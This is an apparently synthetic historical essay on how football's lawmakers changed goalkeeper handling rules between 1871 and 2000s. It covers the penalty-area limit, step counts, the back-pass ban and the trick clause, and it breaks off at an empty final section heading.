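# Goalkeeper handling rules from 1871 to 2026 and the problem of patching rules that players exploit

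## Where the goalkeeper may handle the ball, 1871 to 1912

In association football, each team has eleven players, who move the ball mostly with their feet, and only the goalkeeper may handle it while it is in play. The Football Association (FA), founded in 1863, wrote the code that the modern game developed from. Since 1886, the International Football Association Board (IFAB) has written the rules, called the Laws.

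The FA's first code gave no player a special right to handle the ball, but any player could catch it cleanly, mark the spot with his heel and claim a free kick. The FA dropped that right in 1866, according to the blog post *fair catch* (2012), which draws on Tony Brown's source book on the early FA. By 1870 the FA had banned handling "under any pretence whatever". That same year the Civil Service club proposed an exception for the goalkeeper, or for whichever player stood nearest his own goal, and the FA rejected it. Upton Park revived the idea in 1871, and the FA adopted a rule that let the goalkeeper use his hands "for the protection of his goal".

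The 1871 clause let a goalkeeper handle the ball anywhere on the field, provided he was protecting his goal, and somebody had to judge whether he was. A rule like this, which requires an official to judge conduct by its purpose, is called a standard. A bright-line rule instead defines the breach in advance by a test that anyone can observe. Football's lawmakers spent much of the next forty years turning the goalkeeper's handling privilege from a standard into a bright-line rule.

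The repairs began quickly, and the football historian Petra Tabarelli lists them, with the clubs that proposed them, on her website Nachspielzeiten. In 1873 Queen's Park got the FA to forbid the goalkeeper to carry the ball, and later Laws defined carrying by counting steps. In 1874 Maidenhead and Gitanos got the FA to stop teams from changing goalkeepers during play. The temptation to do so was obvious when a goalkeeper had wandered too far out, though the FA did not specify how far that was. Sheffield Home of Football's *A brief history of the Goalkeeper* recounts that the rival Sheffield code of 1867 defined the goalkeeper as the defender who "for the time being" was nearest his own goal, so the role could pass from man to man as play moved. In 1875 Vale of Leven secured the goalkeeper's right to throw the ball and to strike it.

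Nottingham Forest proposed in 1874 to confine handling to within 5.5 metres (six yards) of the goal, and the Royal Engineers proposed 9.15 metres (ten yards) in 1875. Tabarelli reports in Nachspielzeiten's *Football rules in Trautmann's day* that both proposals failed, but she gives no reason. The limits may have seemed impractical, because the penalty area was still more than 25 years away and an official would probably have had to judge the distance by eye during a scramble.

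### The halfway line, and a goal-area limit that never existed

The first successful limit on where goalkeepers could handle the ball was far looser, confining them to their own half of the field. Tabarelli dates it to 1882 in the Trautmann article, but in Nachspielzeiten's *The back-pass rule* she writes that goalkeepers could handle the ball anywhere until 1887. Her fullest table gives both dates, 1882 for the FA and 1887 for IFAB, and labels the 1887 entry a clarification under the general heading of handball. The FA probably adopted the limit for its own clubs first, and the new international board then wrote it into the common Laws. This inference still needs to be checked against the printed Laws of 1883 to 1886.

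Her accounts disagree on a second point, which the Laws settle. In the Trautmann article she writes that from 1903 to 1912 the goalkeeper could handle only inside the goal area, the small box that reaches six yards out from the posts, and that the lawmakers then extended this to the penalty area. The other two chronologies contain no such limit, and Law 8 in IFAB's *Laws of the Game* (1903) permits the goalkeeper to use his hands "within his own half of the field of play". The same Law mentions the goal area in a rule about charging, which may be the source of the mistake. Opponents could not charge the goalkeeper, meaning barge him with the shoulder, unless he was holding the ball, was obstructing someone or had left the goal area. A newspaper report of the 1912 change also gives the old wording as "within his own half of the field".

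The dates matter because they determine whether the lawmakers loosened or tightened the rule in 1912. At the time, the FA described 115 by 75 yards as the most usual pitch size. On a pitch that size, the goalkeeper's own half covers about 4,300 square yards, the penalty area 792 and the goal area 120. The 1912 change, from his own half to the penalty area, reduced the area where he could handle the ball by over four fifths. If the 1903 limit had been the goal area, the change would have made that area more than six times as large.

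The 1903 text also no longer included the words about protecting the goal. The last entry in Tabarelli's table to mention that purpose dates from 1888, so IFAB probably removed the words when it reworded the goalkeeper's Law in 1901. After that, a goalkeeper in his own half could handle the ball for any reason, as long as he did not carry it.

### Roose and the bounce to halfway

Leigh Richmond Roose, a Welsh amateur who kept goal for clubs including Stoke, Everton and Sunderland, used this freedom more than anyone. He would gather the ball near his goal, bounce it as far as the halfway line and then kick or throw it deep into the other half. Spartacus Educational's *Leigh Roose* quotes his biographer, Spencer Vignes, who calls the tactic "perfectly within the letter of the law".

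IFAB's 1903 definition of carrying covered taking more than two steps while holding the ball "or bouncing it on the ...", so it already applied to a goalkeeper who walked along patting the ball on his palm. It did not mention bouncing the ball on the ground. Football and the First World War's *Leigh Richmond Roose* describes the bounce as "basketball style", and a ball bounced that way is neither held nor, on a literal reading, bounced on the hand. Referees evidently allowed it. This was a loophole in the strict sense, because the wording allowed conduct that the lawmakers seem not to have had in mind.

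William Foulke of Sheffield United did this before Roose, causing a stir when he bounced the ball to halfway against Aston Villa in 1896–97, according to Spartacus Educational. Foulke weighed over 16 stone, so he was harder than most to barge off the ball. Few others copied the run because a goalkeeper carrying the ball outside his goal area could legally be charged by any forward, and he left an empty goal behind him. George Holley, who played with Roose at Sunderland, thought him the only man who could kick or throw accurately enough over long distances to give himself time to get back. Even Roose was sometimes caught out of position. In October 1909 Sheffield United scored against him with a long kick when he had come out too far, and a month earlier the *Athletic News*, in an admiring report, had called running out with the ball "his one failing".

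Popular accounts commonly credit Leigh Richmond Roose with causing the 1912 rule change. Football and the First World War states flatly that the rule exists because of him, and the Commonwealth War Graves Commission's page *Lance Corporal Leigh Richmond Roose MM* calls him "responsible for a rules change". In the most vivid version, published in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, two members of the FA's rules review committee went to Tottenham in January 1912, watched Roose bounce the ball to halfway for Sunderland at every opportunity, and decided to stop it. This cannot be right as told, because Roose had left Sunderland in 1910 and joined Arsenal in December 1911. He played against Sunderland in March 1912.

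In a more sober version, several clubs complained to the FA, and committee members thought Roose was spoiling the spectacle but could not agree on a remedy. This account, from Spartacus Educational, is plausible, but it does not name the clubs or quote any minutes. Scots Football Worldwide's *Peter McWilliam* also reports complaints, about Foulke as well as Roose.

The Celtic Wiki instead traces the change to a 1910 match in which the goalkeepers of Third Lanark and Motherwell both scored. However, it also says that goalkeepers could then handle the ball anywhere on the pitch, which had not been true for over twenty years, and this error makes its account less reliable. Knowing who proposed the change might help decide between the two stories, but the histories disagree on that too. Tabarelli credits the Scottish FA, while Scots Football Worldwide credits the English FA. A Scottish proposal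 would fit slightly better with a Scottish match than with complaints in London about an English club's goalkeeper, but it would not prove either story.

Contemporary accounts are less colourful. *Association*, a piece by the columnist Centre-Half in Wellington's *Dominion* in July 1912, relayed the news from the *Athletic News*. It gave the old and new wording of Law 8 but no reason for the change, and did not mention Roose. The best witness is Sam Hardy, another goalkeeper. In *The outlook*, an article for the *Tamworth Herald* that September, he wrote that some goalkeepers never seemed so happy as when bouncing the ball "almost half-way between their goal and the middle of the field". He said the new Law would affect these men and had not come too soon. Hardy stayed close to his posts and had nothing to lose by the change, so his support for it carries slightly less weight. But he wrote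 of goalkeepers in the plural and named none.

Roose was the most famous of several goalkeepers with this habit, and complaints about him may well have helped bring about the Law change. But nobody has produced a document from 1912 showing that the lawmakers acted because of him. The change hardly affected him, because IFAB made it in June and, according to Spartacus Educational, he had played his last First Division match that April.

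### A dispute about territory

The evidence suggests that the limits on where goalkeepers could handle the ball were not a response to time-wasting, although a common story says that every restriction on goalkeepers was. Neither the Laws of 1903 and 1912 nor the press reports of the change connect these limits with delay, and the later accounts of Roose don't either. Hardy thought that a goalkeeper had the use of his hands in order to defend "his eight yards of space", so it was somewhat unfair to use them halfway up the field. He also wondered whether the authorities hoped for fewer goalless draws, but doubted that they would get them.

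Roose defended the bounce for its speed. He told a journalist that it puzzled the forwards and laid the foundations for "swift, incisive counter-attacking play". In *Leigh Roose on Goalkeeping*, Roose (1906) wanted "every return quick". The War Graves Commission records that he once held on to the ball and chatted with the crowd until the referee penalised him, but it treats this as a prank and links the new Law to the bouncing.

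The lawmakers knew about time-wasting and dealt with it separately from goalkeeper handling. The Football Association's *Referees' Chart* (1912), an annotated edition of the Laws, reminds referees that they have authority "to prevent deliberate waste of time", but the reminder is in the notes on the length of the match, far from the Law on goalkeepers. Tabarelli's table has no entry on time-wasting by goalkeepers until 1949. A goalkeeper in 1912 also had his own reason to release the ball quickly, since opponents could charge him for as long as he held it. The FA advised him in the chart to "get rid of the ball at once" so that he would stay on his feet.

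### Why the 1912 line held

The Law that took effect in the 1912–13 season changed a few words of its predecessor, allowing the goalkeeper to use his hands "within his own penalty area" rather than his own half. That is still the boundary more than a century later, and few other limits on goalkeepers have lasted so well. IFAB has tidied the wording around it, and in 2019 clarified that outside the area a goalkeeper is under the same handling restrictions as any other player.

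Part of the reason is that the penalty area was already marked. Before 1902, a foul anywhere within twelve yards of the goal line, across the full width of the pitch, could bring a penalty kick. IFAB thought this too severe (Sunderland Daily Echo, 1902, *The new penalty kick rule*) and replaced the strip with a marked box in front of the goal, eighteen yards deep. By 1912 groundsmen had been painting that box for ten years, and referees had been watching it closely because a foul inside it could lead to a penalty kick and a goal. When Nottingham Forest and the Royal Engineers asked for a boundary in the 1870s, the pitch had no such marking to use.

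Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the halfway line was painted too. It was harder to see from a distance, and the FA allowed clubs to plant flags beside it for when it grew faint, but nobody complained that Roose's position was hard to determine. Everyone could see that he was in his own half. The test was clear but measured the wrong thing, since on a pitch of the usual size a goalkeeper could be 57 yards from the goal he was supposed to be guarding and still be within the Law. The purpose clause of 1871 had the opposite weakness. It stated exactly what the privilege was for but gave officials nothing visible to check. If the clause did survive until 1901, it was still in force when Foulke made his run against Villa, and it doesn't seem to have stopped him.

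The penalty area did fairly well on both counts. It is a rough proxy for "near enough to be defending the goal", since at 44 yards wide it includes corners from which nobody is likely to shoot. But goalkeepers make most of their saves inside it, and Roose did most of his handling to start attacks outside it. Honest goalkeepers therefore gave up very little, and Hardy reckoned that the need to go beyond the area arose so seldom that he could ignore it. Goalkeepers also had little to gain by cheating at the edge, because an extra yard is worth almost nothing and the referee, the forwards and much of the crowd can easily see a handling offence there. The restriction did change how teams played. Scots Football Worldwide estimates that it pushed the game back by thirty to forty yards, about the distance from the halfway line to the edge of the penalty area.

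The new boundary limited only where the goalkeeper could handle the ball. Inside the area, the old definition of carrying still applied, and it did not cover bouncing the ball, so he could still move about while bouncing it.

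## How many steps the goalkeeper may take, 1931 to 2000

After 1912 a goalkeeper could no longer bounce the ball to the halfway line, but inside his penalty area the only limit on his movement was the ban on carrying. IFAB's 1903 Laws had defined carrying as taking more than two steps with the ball. By the 1931–32 season the allowance had doubled. The Football Association's *Referees Chart and Players Guide to the Laws of the Game* (1931) defined carrying as taking more than four steps while holding the ball or bouncing it on the hand. The FA told referees that a goalkeeper must not "walk about" patting the ball on his palm, and to penalise him after the fourth step.

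Sources date the start of the "four-step rule" to 1931, 1967 or 1982. The FA's chart supports 1931, although IFAB may have raised the number some years earlier. Petra Tabarelli, on Nachspielzeiten, dates a two-step rule from 1920 to 1967 and the four-step rule from then on. This cannot be right, because the two-step rule was in the Laws by 1903 and the four-step rule by 1931. AskTheRef's *History of Rule Changes* (2025), a compilation on a website where referees answer questions, dates the four-step rule to 1982.

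The later dates mark changes to the rule, but the number of steps stayed the same. In 1967 IFAB changed what a goalkeeper had to do before he could start counting his steps again from one. In 1982 it restricted his right to pick the ball up again after letting it go. The confusion goes back to the time of the 1967 change, which people then described as the introduction of the four-step rule.

### The bounce that restarted the count

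The 1931 definition did not mention bouncing the ball on the ground, the gap Roose had used. By the 1963–64 Laws, IFAB explicitly allowed bouncing by defining carrying as taking more than four steps while holding the ball "without bouncing it on the ...". A goalkeeper could therefore keep moving with the ball by bouncing it after every four steps.

IFAB may have adopted this wording when it reorganised the Laws in 1937–38. Tabarelli found no change affecting goalkeepers' play between 1949 and 1964, which also points to an early date, though her dates for the step rule are unreliable. Some goalkeepers had apparently tried to avoid even bouncing the ball. In one of the official decisions printed beside the Laws, IFAB ruled against a goalkeeper who took four steps, touched the ball to the ground without letting go of it, and then walked on.

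Goalkeepers used the bounce to waste time. *Leave The Goalie Alone!* (October 1967), in New Zealand's *Press*, described goalkeepers jogging around the penalty area for up to half a minute when their side was winning. At two or three steps a second, half a minute would take fifteen to twenty-two bounces. The unnamed writer was mostly describing football overseas, and the half-minute seems to be an impression rather than a timed figure.

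According to the same article in the Press, the trick had become worthwhile because forwards in many countries had stopped charging goalkeepers who held on to the ball. The 1963–64 Laws still allowed such charges, but bodily contact had gone out of fashion. The Press saw a greater need for a new rule in those countries, "solely because" of this unofficial protection, than in New Zealand, where forwards still harassed goalkeepers. If the writer was right, the permission to bounce the ball had done little harm while holding it was dangerous, and became useful to time-wasters once forwards left them alone.

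IFAB rewrote the clause in 1967. The IFAB Laws for 1967–68 made it an offence for a goalkeeper to take more than four steps while "holding, bouncing or throwing the ball in the air and catching it again". The count now restarted only when another player touched the ball. Including the throw was sensible, since goalkeepers who could no longer restart the count by bouncing the ball might otherwise have done so by tossing it up and catching it. IFAB also dropped the decision about touching the ball to the ground, which the new wording had made unnecessary.

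IFAB added a clause alongside the step limit against tactics that, in the referee's opinion, a goalkeeper used merely to hold up the game. From then on the Law had both a bright-line rule, which required the referee to count steps, and a standard, which required him to judge the goalkeeper's purpose. The penalty for either offence was an indirect free kick, from which a goal counts only if a second player touches the ball.

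Tabarelli writes on Nachspielzeiten that in 1968, at the FA's suggestion, IFAB stopped goalkeepers from taking four more steps after a bounce. But the 1967–68 Laws already had that effect, and IFAB left the step clause unchanged in the 1969–70 edition. The 1968 decision was either a clarification or the 1967 change with the wrong date.

### Forcing a fifth step

The New Zealand article was mainly a complaint about what the 1967 patch would do to honest goalkeepers. The New Zealand Football Association had decided to adopt the new wording for the following season. The old wording let a goalkeeper with forwards in his way bounce the ball and keep moving until he found room to kick, but the new wording allowed him only four steps in all. The Press warned that if New Zealand's forwards kept harassing goalkeepers, they would force them to exceed the limit and concede free kicks.

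This was a prediction, and the article does not count any such free kicks or describe a match in which it happened, but the reasoning is sound. Forwards had always had some reason to crowd a goalkeeper, who might drop the ball or hurry his kick. The new wording, which was meant to stop goalkeepers from delaying the game, gave forwards another reason, because they could win a free kick close to his goal by blocking his path for a couple of seconds, without touching the ball.

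The writer wanted New Zealand to add a local rule protecting any goalkeeper who had the ball safely in his hands. The national association may have had the power to do this, since according to Nachspielzeiten, IFAB let each national association decide in 1967 how far opponents could go in tackling the goalkeeper.

The first patch needed a second within about two years, and by 1969 IFAB had its own, narrower remedy. An existing decision dealt with players who stepped from side to side in front of an opponent, waving their arms to delay him. In the 1969–70 Laws, IFAB extended it to anyone who tried to prevent the goalkeeper from putting the ball into play as the step clause required. The referee had to caution the offender (a formal warning) and give the goalkeeper's team an indirect free kick. Forwards could still fairly charge a goalkeeper who was holding the ball, and they still could under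 the 1991 Laws. No document connects the remedy with complaints like the one from New Zealand, but it cites the step clause by number, so IFAB clearly had that clause in mind.

### A pass to a defender and back, 1982 to 1985

Under the 1967 wording, only steps taken while holding, bouncing or throwing the ball counted. A goalkeeper could put the ball on the ground, push it along with his feet, and pick it up again with some of his four steps unused. IFAB probably made its 1982 amendment to stop this. The evidence is the wording, since neither the Law books nor the compilations describe a goalkeeper doing it.

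In AskTheRef's summary of the 1982 text, a goalkeeper commits an offence by taking more than four steps before releasing the ball "and" then touching it again before another player does. Read literally, the "and" made the two acts a single offence, so a goalkeeper who took ten steps and then kicked the ball upfield had done nothing wrong. The ban on touching the ball again also did not specify the hands, so a goalkeeper who rolled the ball out and dribbled it was breaking the Law. The compiler of the summary may have introduced these flaws, but the next year's version corrected both, which suggests that they came from IFAB.

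In the 1983–84 Laws, IFAB changed "and" to "or" and banned only a second touch "with his hands". It specified that steps "in any direction" counted, and that the ban applied whether the goalkeeper had released the ball "before, during or after" his four steps. These additions seem to answer objections that goalkeepers might have raised, such as that sideways steps were not carrying, or that a goalkeeper who released the ball after two steps still had two left. This too is an inference, since nobody seems to have recorded such arguments.

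A goalkeeper could still catch a cross, take three steps and roll the ball to a defender inside the penalty area. If the defender passed it back, the goalkeeper could pick it up and start walking again.

Under the 1982 wording, this is legal because the goalkeeper took only three steps before releasing the ball and did not handle it again until the defender had touched it. When he picks it up, it is under his control again, so he may take four more steps.

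The 1983 wording also permitted this. Its ban on a second touch was tighter, but it still ended once "another player" had touched or played the ball, and the defender counted as another player. The goalkeeper and defender could repeat the exchange as long as no forward came near. A referee could stop them only by deciding, under the time-wasting clause, that they were merely holding up the game.

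The 1985 wording forbids the goalkeeper from picking up the return pass. IFAB replaced "another player" with a more exact description, which FIFA's *Laws of the Game and Universal Guide for Referees* (1989) prints in full. The goalkeeper could still handle the ball again after an opponent touched it anywhere, but a touch by a player "of the same team" counted only "outside of the penalty area". The defender in the example is inside the area, so his touch does not count. The goalkeeper commits the offence when he picks up the ball, regardless of the three steps he took earlier and even if he then stands still.

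No report from the time seems to describe goalkeepers and defenders doing this, so the loophole is inferred from the wording. The inference is fairly strong, because it is hard to see why IFAB would distinguish between a team-mate inside the area and one outside it unless short passes inside the area had become a nuisance. The evidence for the bounce is better, since a newspaper described goalkeepers using it.

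The 1985 patch had an obvious loophole. If a defender stood a yard outside the penalty area, his touch counted and the goalkeeper could pick up the return pass. This was displacement, in which a patch moves exploitation from one kind of conduct to another that serves the same end, and the wording openly allowed it. The new method was slightly riskier because the ball had further to travel, but it wasted just as much time against opponents who hung back. IFAB did not deal with this until 1992, when it banned goalkeepers from handling deliberate kicks from their team-mates.

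### What counts as possession, 1991 and 1993

Since the 1980s rewordings, the goalkeeper's obligations had begun when he took control of the ball, but the Law did not define control. This mattered more after IFAB banned the second touch, because a goalkeeper now had a reason to deny having controlled the ball. He could pat down a weak shot instead of catching it, move the ball about with his feet until a forward came close, and only then pick it up. If patting it down did not amount to control, picking it up counted as his first handling and he still had all four steps.

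IFAB settled the point in a decision printed in FIFA's *Laws of the Game and Universal Guide for Referees* (1991). A goalkeeper was in control once he touched the ball with any part of his hands or arms. Possession included "intentionally parrying the ball", so a goalkeeper who patted a shot down on purpose could not pick it up until somebody else had played it. Possession did not include a ball that the referee thought had rebounded from him accidentally, for example after a save.

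Without the exception, every touch would have counted as possession, and a goalkeeper who blocked a hard shot and then fell on the loose ball would have given away a free kick in front of his own goal. Nobody wanted to forbid such ordinary goalkeeping. But the exception meant that the referee had to judge intent. He could easily see whether a hand had touched the ball, but it was much harder to decide whether the goalkeeper could have caught a shot that he pushed to the ground. In the preface, FIFA explained only that the decision defined an important term more clearly. It did not mention anyone abusing the old wording, so the claim that goalkeepers deliberately parried the ball to waste time is again an inference.

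In 1993 IFAB reorganised the clause to list taking too many steps and handling the ball a second time as separate offences, followed by the back-pass ban and then time-wasting. It made the rule on second handling subject to the back-pass ban, since the two now overlapped. A team-mate's touch outside the area still allowed the goalkeeper to handle the ball again, unless the team-mate had deliberately kicked it to him.

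IFAB also made a smaller change, removing the word "merely" from the time-wasting clause, which had covered tactics "designed merely to hold up the game". Before then, a goalkeeper who was wasting time could argue that the clause did not apply to him if he also had another purpose, such as waiting for his defenders to move upfield. That argument was weaker after 1993.

### Counting steps to measure time

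The definition of carrying was 19 words long in 1963–64. The equivalent clause was 30 words long in 1967, 70 in 1983 and 96 in 1985, when it also covered second handling. Most of the added words specified what did and did not interrupt the count of four steps.

The number of steps a goalkeeper took was a poor measure of delay. Queen's Park had proposed the ban on carrying in 1873 to stop goalkeepers from running with the ball, and counting steps suited that purpose because steps roughly track distance. By 1967 the lawmakers were using the same count against time-wasting. But a goalkeeper who stood still with the ball in his arms took no steps, and one who walked three steps could then wait for as long as the referee would tolerate and still have one left. Four walking steps take about two seconds, so a goalkeeper could also save time and still break the rule by hurrying to the edge of his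 area to start an attack.

IFAB knew that limiting steps was not enough to prevent delay. The 1963–64 Laws already included a decision against goalkeepers who lay on the ball longer than necessary, which held up play without any steps being taken. The penalty was a caution for the first offence and a sending-off for the second. A general clause on time-wasting followed in 1967. Both provisions dealt with delay directly, but they depended on the referee's opinion, and a referee who acted on them had to accuse the goalkeeper of bad intent. A decision based on counting steps was much easier to defend, so it is understandable that IFAB kept improving the step clause even though it measured steps rather than delay.

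For a while, goalkeepers faced both a step limit and a time limit. According to The Independent's *Law changes for 1997-98*, referees had to enforce the four-step limit and also treat holding the ball for longer than five to six seconds as time-wasting. A goalkeeper could now break either limit while staying within the other.

In February 2000 IFAB removed the limit on steps and wrote a six-second limit into the Law itself. Sportcal (2000) reported that the change was meant to speed up play and deter time-wasting. Goalkeepers could now walk as far as they liked within the penalty area if they released the ball within six seconds.

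Unlike most earlier changes, this one left referees with less to check, because they no longer had to decide what counted as a step or whether a bounce interrupted the count. The new clause, as AskTheRef quotes it, has 18 words, one fewer than the 1963 definition. IFAB had revised all the Laws in 1997, so some of the trimming may date from then.

IFAB could drop the step count because the 1912 boundary already limited how far a goalkeeper could carry the ball. The count was needed only to prevent delay, and a limit in seconds did that directly. IFAB kept the ban on handling the ball a second time, because without it a goalkeeper could have put the ball down after five seconds, picked it up again and restarted the time limit.

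## Passing back to the goalkeeper, 1992 to 2021

The 1985 Laws stopped a goalkeeper from rolling the ball to a defender inside the penalty area and picking up the return. But a defender who had won the ball himself could still pass it to the goalkeeper's hands from anywhere on the pitch. Tabarelli reports on Nachspielzeiten that IFAB had discussed these back-passes at its 1981 annual meeting and decided they did not waste time, because opponents had the right to intervene.

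Opponents could challenge for a back-pass only before the goalkeeper picked it up, and he usually reached it first. After that, they could do little except wait. In the final of the 1992 European Championship, the last major tournament before the ban, Germany's Jürgen Klinsmann jogged after Denmark's back-passes knowing that Peter Schmeichel would pick them up. The football writer Adam Hurrey describes the scene in an article that GhanaSoccernet reprinted from ESPN.

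Some teams passed back to their goalkeeper straight from the kick-off. Dick Sawdon Smith, president of a local referees' association in England, wrote in its magazine, Reading RA (1992), that professional goalkeepers could at least kick the ball into the opponents' half. Schoolboys copied the tactic, but their goalkeepers could seldom reach the halfway line, so the team ended up worse off than at the kick-off. In *Unsure Footing*, from the podcast 99% Invisible, Hurrey recalled teams taking free kicks in the opponents' half and sending the ball all the way back to their own goalkeeper.

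### From the 1990 World Cup to the ban

IFAB changed its mind after the 1990 World Cup in Italy, which many people found slow and cynical. The usual example is Ireland's match against Egypt, in which the Irish goalkeeper, Packie Bonner, supposedly held the ball for a total of six minutes. On the podcast, Hurrey called this "one story" and said "someone" had added up the time, but he didn't name the person or explain the method. The figure is plausible, since Bonner could have reached it by holding the ball for ten seconds 36 times, or once every two and a half minutes. But the total would also include shots and crosses that he caught, so a ban on back-passes would have removed only part of it.

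In December 1990 Daniel Jeandupeux, who managed Caen in the French first division, wrote to FIFA's technical committee to propose a ban, after analysing data on the league's goalkeepers. His data was a sounder basis for a new Law than one notorious World Cup game, because ordinary league matches could show whether the problem was routine.

Six months later FIFA was planning an experiment, and IFAB allowed it to ban back-passes at the 1991 under-17 world championship. Tabarelli calls the trial a success but does not explain how anyone judged it. The trial was probably more than a formality, since, according to The Independent's *Football* report on the board's February 1993 meeting, IFAB had tried several changes at youth tournaments and by no means all of them became Law.

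IFAB adopted the ban in Newport, Wales, on 30 May 1992. In the preface to that year's Laws, FIFA's president, João Havelange, described the changes as a "determined effort" to clamp down on time-wasting and bring back attacking football. In October 1997, FIFA defended the ban in a sterner statement, "Goalkeepers are not above the Law", in which it called the use of the hands a rare privilege that goalkeepers should not abuse. Later writers often quote this statement, and both the podcast and Hurrey's article mistakenly present it as FIFA's announcement of the new rule.

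### Three gaps in the wording

The ban that IFAB added to Law XII applied whenever a player "deliberately kicks the ball to his own goalkeeper". If the goalkeeper then touched the ball with his hands, the other team got an indirect free kick from that spot. The wording was much shorter than the step clause, but players and referees could argue about almost every part of it.

The rule applied only to balls kicked "deliberately", so a goalkeeper could still pick up a deflection or a miskick. This gave defenders some reason to make a pass look like a poor clearance. The Independent's *The Diary* (1992) called the rule "a referee's nightmare in practice", pointing out that people already argued over whether own goals were intentional. FIFA had sent out notes on what counted as an intentional pass, but referees still had to decide what the defender had meant to do.

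"Kicks" meant using the foot. The referees in Reading learned at their August meeting that players could still pass back with their shins, knees, chests and heads. They could also send the goalkeeper a throw-in, the restart by hand after the ball crosses the touchline.

The phrase "to his own goalkeeper" suggested that the defender had to be aiming at the goalkeeper. A defender might therefore get around the rule by kicking the ball into an empty part of the penalty area for the goalkeeper to collect, or by chipping it to a team-mate who would head it on. Under later refereeing guidance in the United States, a goalkeeper committed an offence if he handled a ball that a team-mate had deliberately kicked and he was the next player to touch it, even if the kick was not meant for him. He could still pick up the ball if another team-mate headed it on first.

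The goalkeeper could not get round the ban by dribbling the ball before picking it up. In an example from Reading RA, a defender takes a short goal kick to his goalkeeper, who is waiting just outside the penalty area. The goalkeeper dribbles the ball into the area and picks it up. This was an offence, because the last team-mate to touch the ball had kicked it to him.

### Kneeling in Germany, and then in Leeds

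Players exploited the word "kicks" before the ban took effect. The ban was due to start with the Olympic football tournament in the last week of July 1992. By 17 July, The Independent's diary was reporting that German professionals were kneeing the ball back to their goalkeepers. A referee had sent off a Fortuna Cologne player for doing this, the club was appealing, and the German federation admitted it was confused.

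Sepp Blatter, FIFA's general secretary, promised to act before the first Olympic match. He wanted wording that would "take away any loopholes that may be against the spirit of football", according to The Independent's *Football* report from Barcelona. FIFA met the deadline by issuing Circular 488 on 24 July, the day Italy played the United States.

The United States Soccer Federation (USSF) reproduced the circular in *TRICKERY AND THE DELIBERATE KICK TO THE GOALKEEPER* (2007), an answer to a referee. FIFA confirmed that a player could pass back with his head, chest or knee, but not if he used "a deliberate trick" to get round the ban. Its two examples were a player flicking the ball up with his feet so that he can head it to his goalkeeper, and a player kneeling down to push the ball back with his knee.

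English accounts usually credit all this to Brian Laws, a Nottingham Forest defender. In Hurrey's version, Laws tested the new rule at the Makita Tournament, a pre-season event in Leeds, by kneeling to head the ball to Mark Crossley, the Forest goalkeeper. Hurrey writes that this forced FIFA to declare such tricks unsporting a few days later.

The dates rule this out. FIFA sent its circular a week before Forest's first match in the tournament, which was on 1 August according to *Makita Tournament (London-England) 1988-1994*, a page on the football statistics site RSSSF. Laws and Crossley both played that day, but Andrews's match report, *Football* (1992), does not mention the header. FIFA's kneeling example also involves the knee, as in Germany, not the head. Hodgson's newspaper preview of the 1993 IFAB meeting, *Football*, traced the proposed amendment to a German defender too. Laws may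 well have done what Hurrey describes, but FIFA had already responded to the trick. As with Roose in 1912, it is not clear that the player people remember prompted the rule.

### How the trick clause works

IFAB put the substance of the circular into the Laws in February 1993, as one of the decisions printed beside Law XII. It left out FIFA's two examples and the statement that the referee needed only to be convinced of the player's motive. The offence still depended on purpose, since a player committed it if, in the referee's opinion, he used a deliberate trick to circumvent the ban.

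A defender who has the ball at his feet, with no opponent near him, commits an offence if he flicks it up and heads it to his goalkeeper. The header is legal in itself, and nobody would object if he headed an opponent's cross back in the same way. The flick makes it an offence because he put the ball in the air himself so that he could use his head instead of his foot.

This distinction fits the ban's purpose. A defender can head the ball back only when it is in the air, which in ordinary play often depends on his opponents, so he can't do it whenever his team wants a rest. But by flicking the ball up or kneeling to head it, he could turn almost any back-pass into a legal one.

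The clause also punished a trick more severely than an ordinary back-pass. If a defender kicked the ball to his goalkeeper, his team conceded a free kick only if the goalkeeper handled the ball instead of kicking it clear, and the Law did not require a caution. A defender who tried a trick received a caution and conceded a free kick from the place where he tried it, and IFAB specified that it was "irrelevant" whether the goalkeeper then touched the ball. A second caution meant a sending-off, while a successful trick could save his team only a few seconds.

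By leaving out the examples, IFAB avoided a problem it had faced in the 1980s. It had spent much of that decade rewording the step clause to specify which movements counted, and goalkeepers could tell from each version which movements did not. Defenders could have got around a ban on kneeling and flicking by inventing another method, but the trick clause covered methods that nobody had thought of. The 1871 rule that let a goalkeeper handle the ball to protect his goal was similarly open-ended, though the trick clause was much narrower. The referee usually had to decide only whether a team-mate had used his foot, and he had to consider motives only when something odd happened.

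The drawback was that referees came to disagree about what was odd. The 2007 question to the USSF came from a referee who had qualified in 1992. His instructors had taught him to caution both players if one chipped the ball to the other, who headed it back to the goalkeeper. On a refresher course fifteen years later, everyone told him this was legal, and the instructor said he would congratulate the players on their inventiveness.

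The USSF largely sided with the instructor. It told referees to ask whether the action was a natural part of play or contrived only to get round the Law, and to let play continue if they were in doubt. It associated tricks mainly with restarts such as free kicks, so it did not consider a player guilty of trickery if he went down on his hands and knees to head the ball during open play. By that reading, Laws would not have been punished for his header if he made it in open play. In 1992 FIFA had used a kneeling player as one of its two examples of a trick. The essential wording had hardly changed since then, but American referees had become much more lenient.

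It is hard to tell how much the clause deterred players. Accounts of the 1992–93 season describe panicky clearances and goalkeepers' blunders but do not mention kneeling passes, which suggests that the kneeling pass never became common. The threat of a caution may explain this. Defenders may also have found it awkward to kneel over the ball while a forward was running at them.

### Throw-ins and free kicks, 1997

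Goalkeepers could still handle the ball from a team-mate's throw-in. The trick clause did not prevent this, because an ordinary throw to a team-mate was not a trick. The Reading referees noted the gap in the summer of 1992, but IFAB took five years to close it. From 1997, a goalkeeper who handled the ball in this way conceded an indirect free kick, according to the year-by-year list in *History of the Laws of the Game* (2017).

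The throw-in may have done less harm than the back-pass, which would help explain the delay. A team gets a throw-in only when an opponent was the last to touch the ball before it went out, so defenders could not use this method at will. IFAB again based the offence on something anyone could see, in this case whether the ball came directly from the throw. A goalkeeper may handle it if another player has touched it on the way.

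The 1997 revision also dealt with tricks at free kicks. According to the minutes that Tabarelli quotes, the referee had to caution a player who used a trick while taking a free kick, and then have the kick retaken, so the offender's team kept the ball. The American referee who wrote to the USSF thought this was "kind of dumb" and asked why the opponents did not get a free kick instead.

IFAB seems to have treated the trick as part of taking the kick, before the ball was properly in play. A referee can caution a player at any time, but a free kick to the other team normally requires an offence committed during play. The 2007–08 wording, quoted in USSF (2008), fits this explanation because it awarded the opponents a free kick only for a trick "while the ball is in play". In 2008 IFAB moved the trick clause from the decisions into the Law itself.

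### The goal-kick flick, 2019 to 2021

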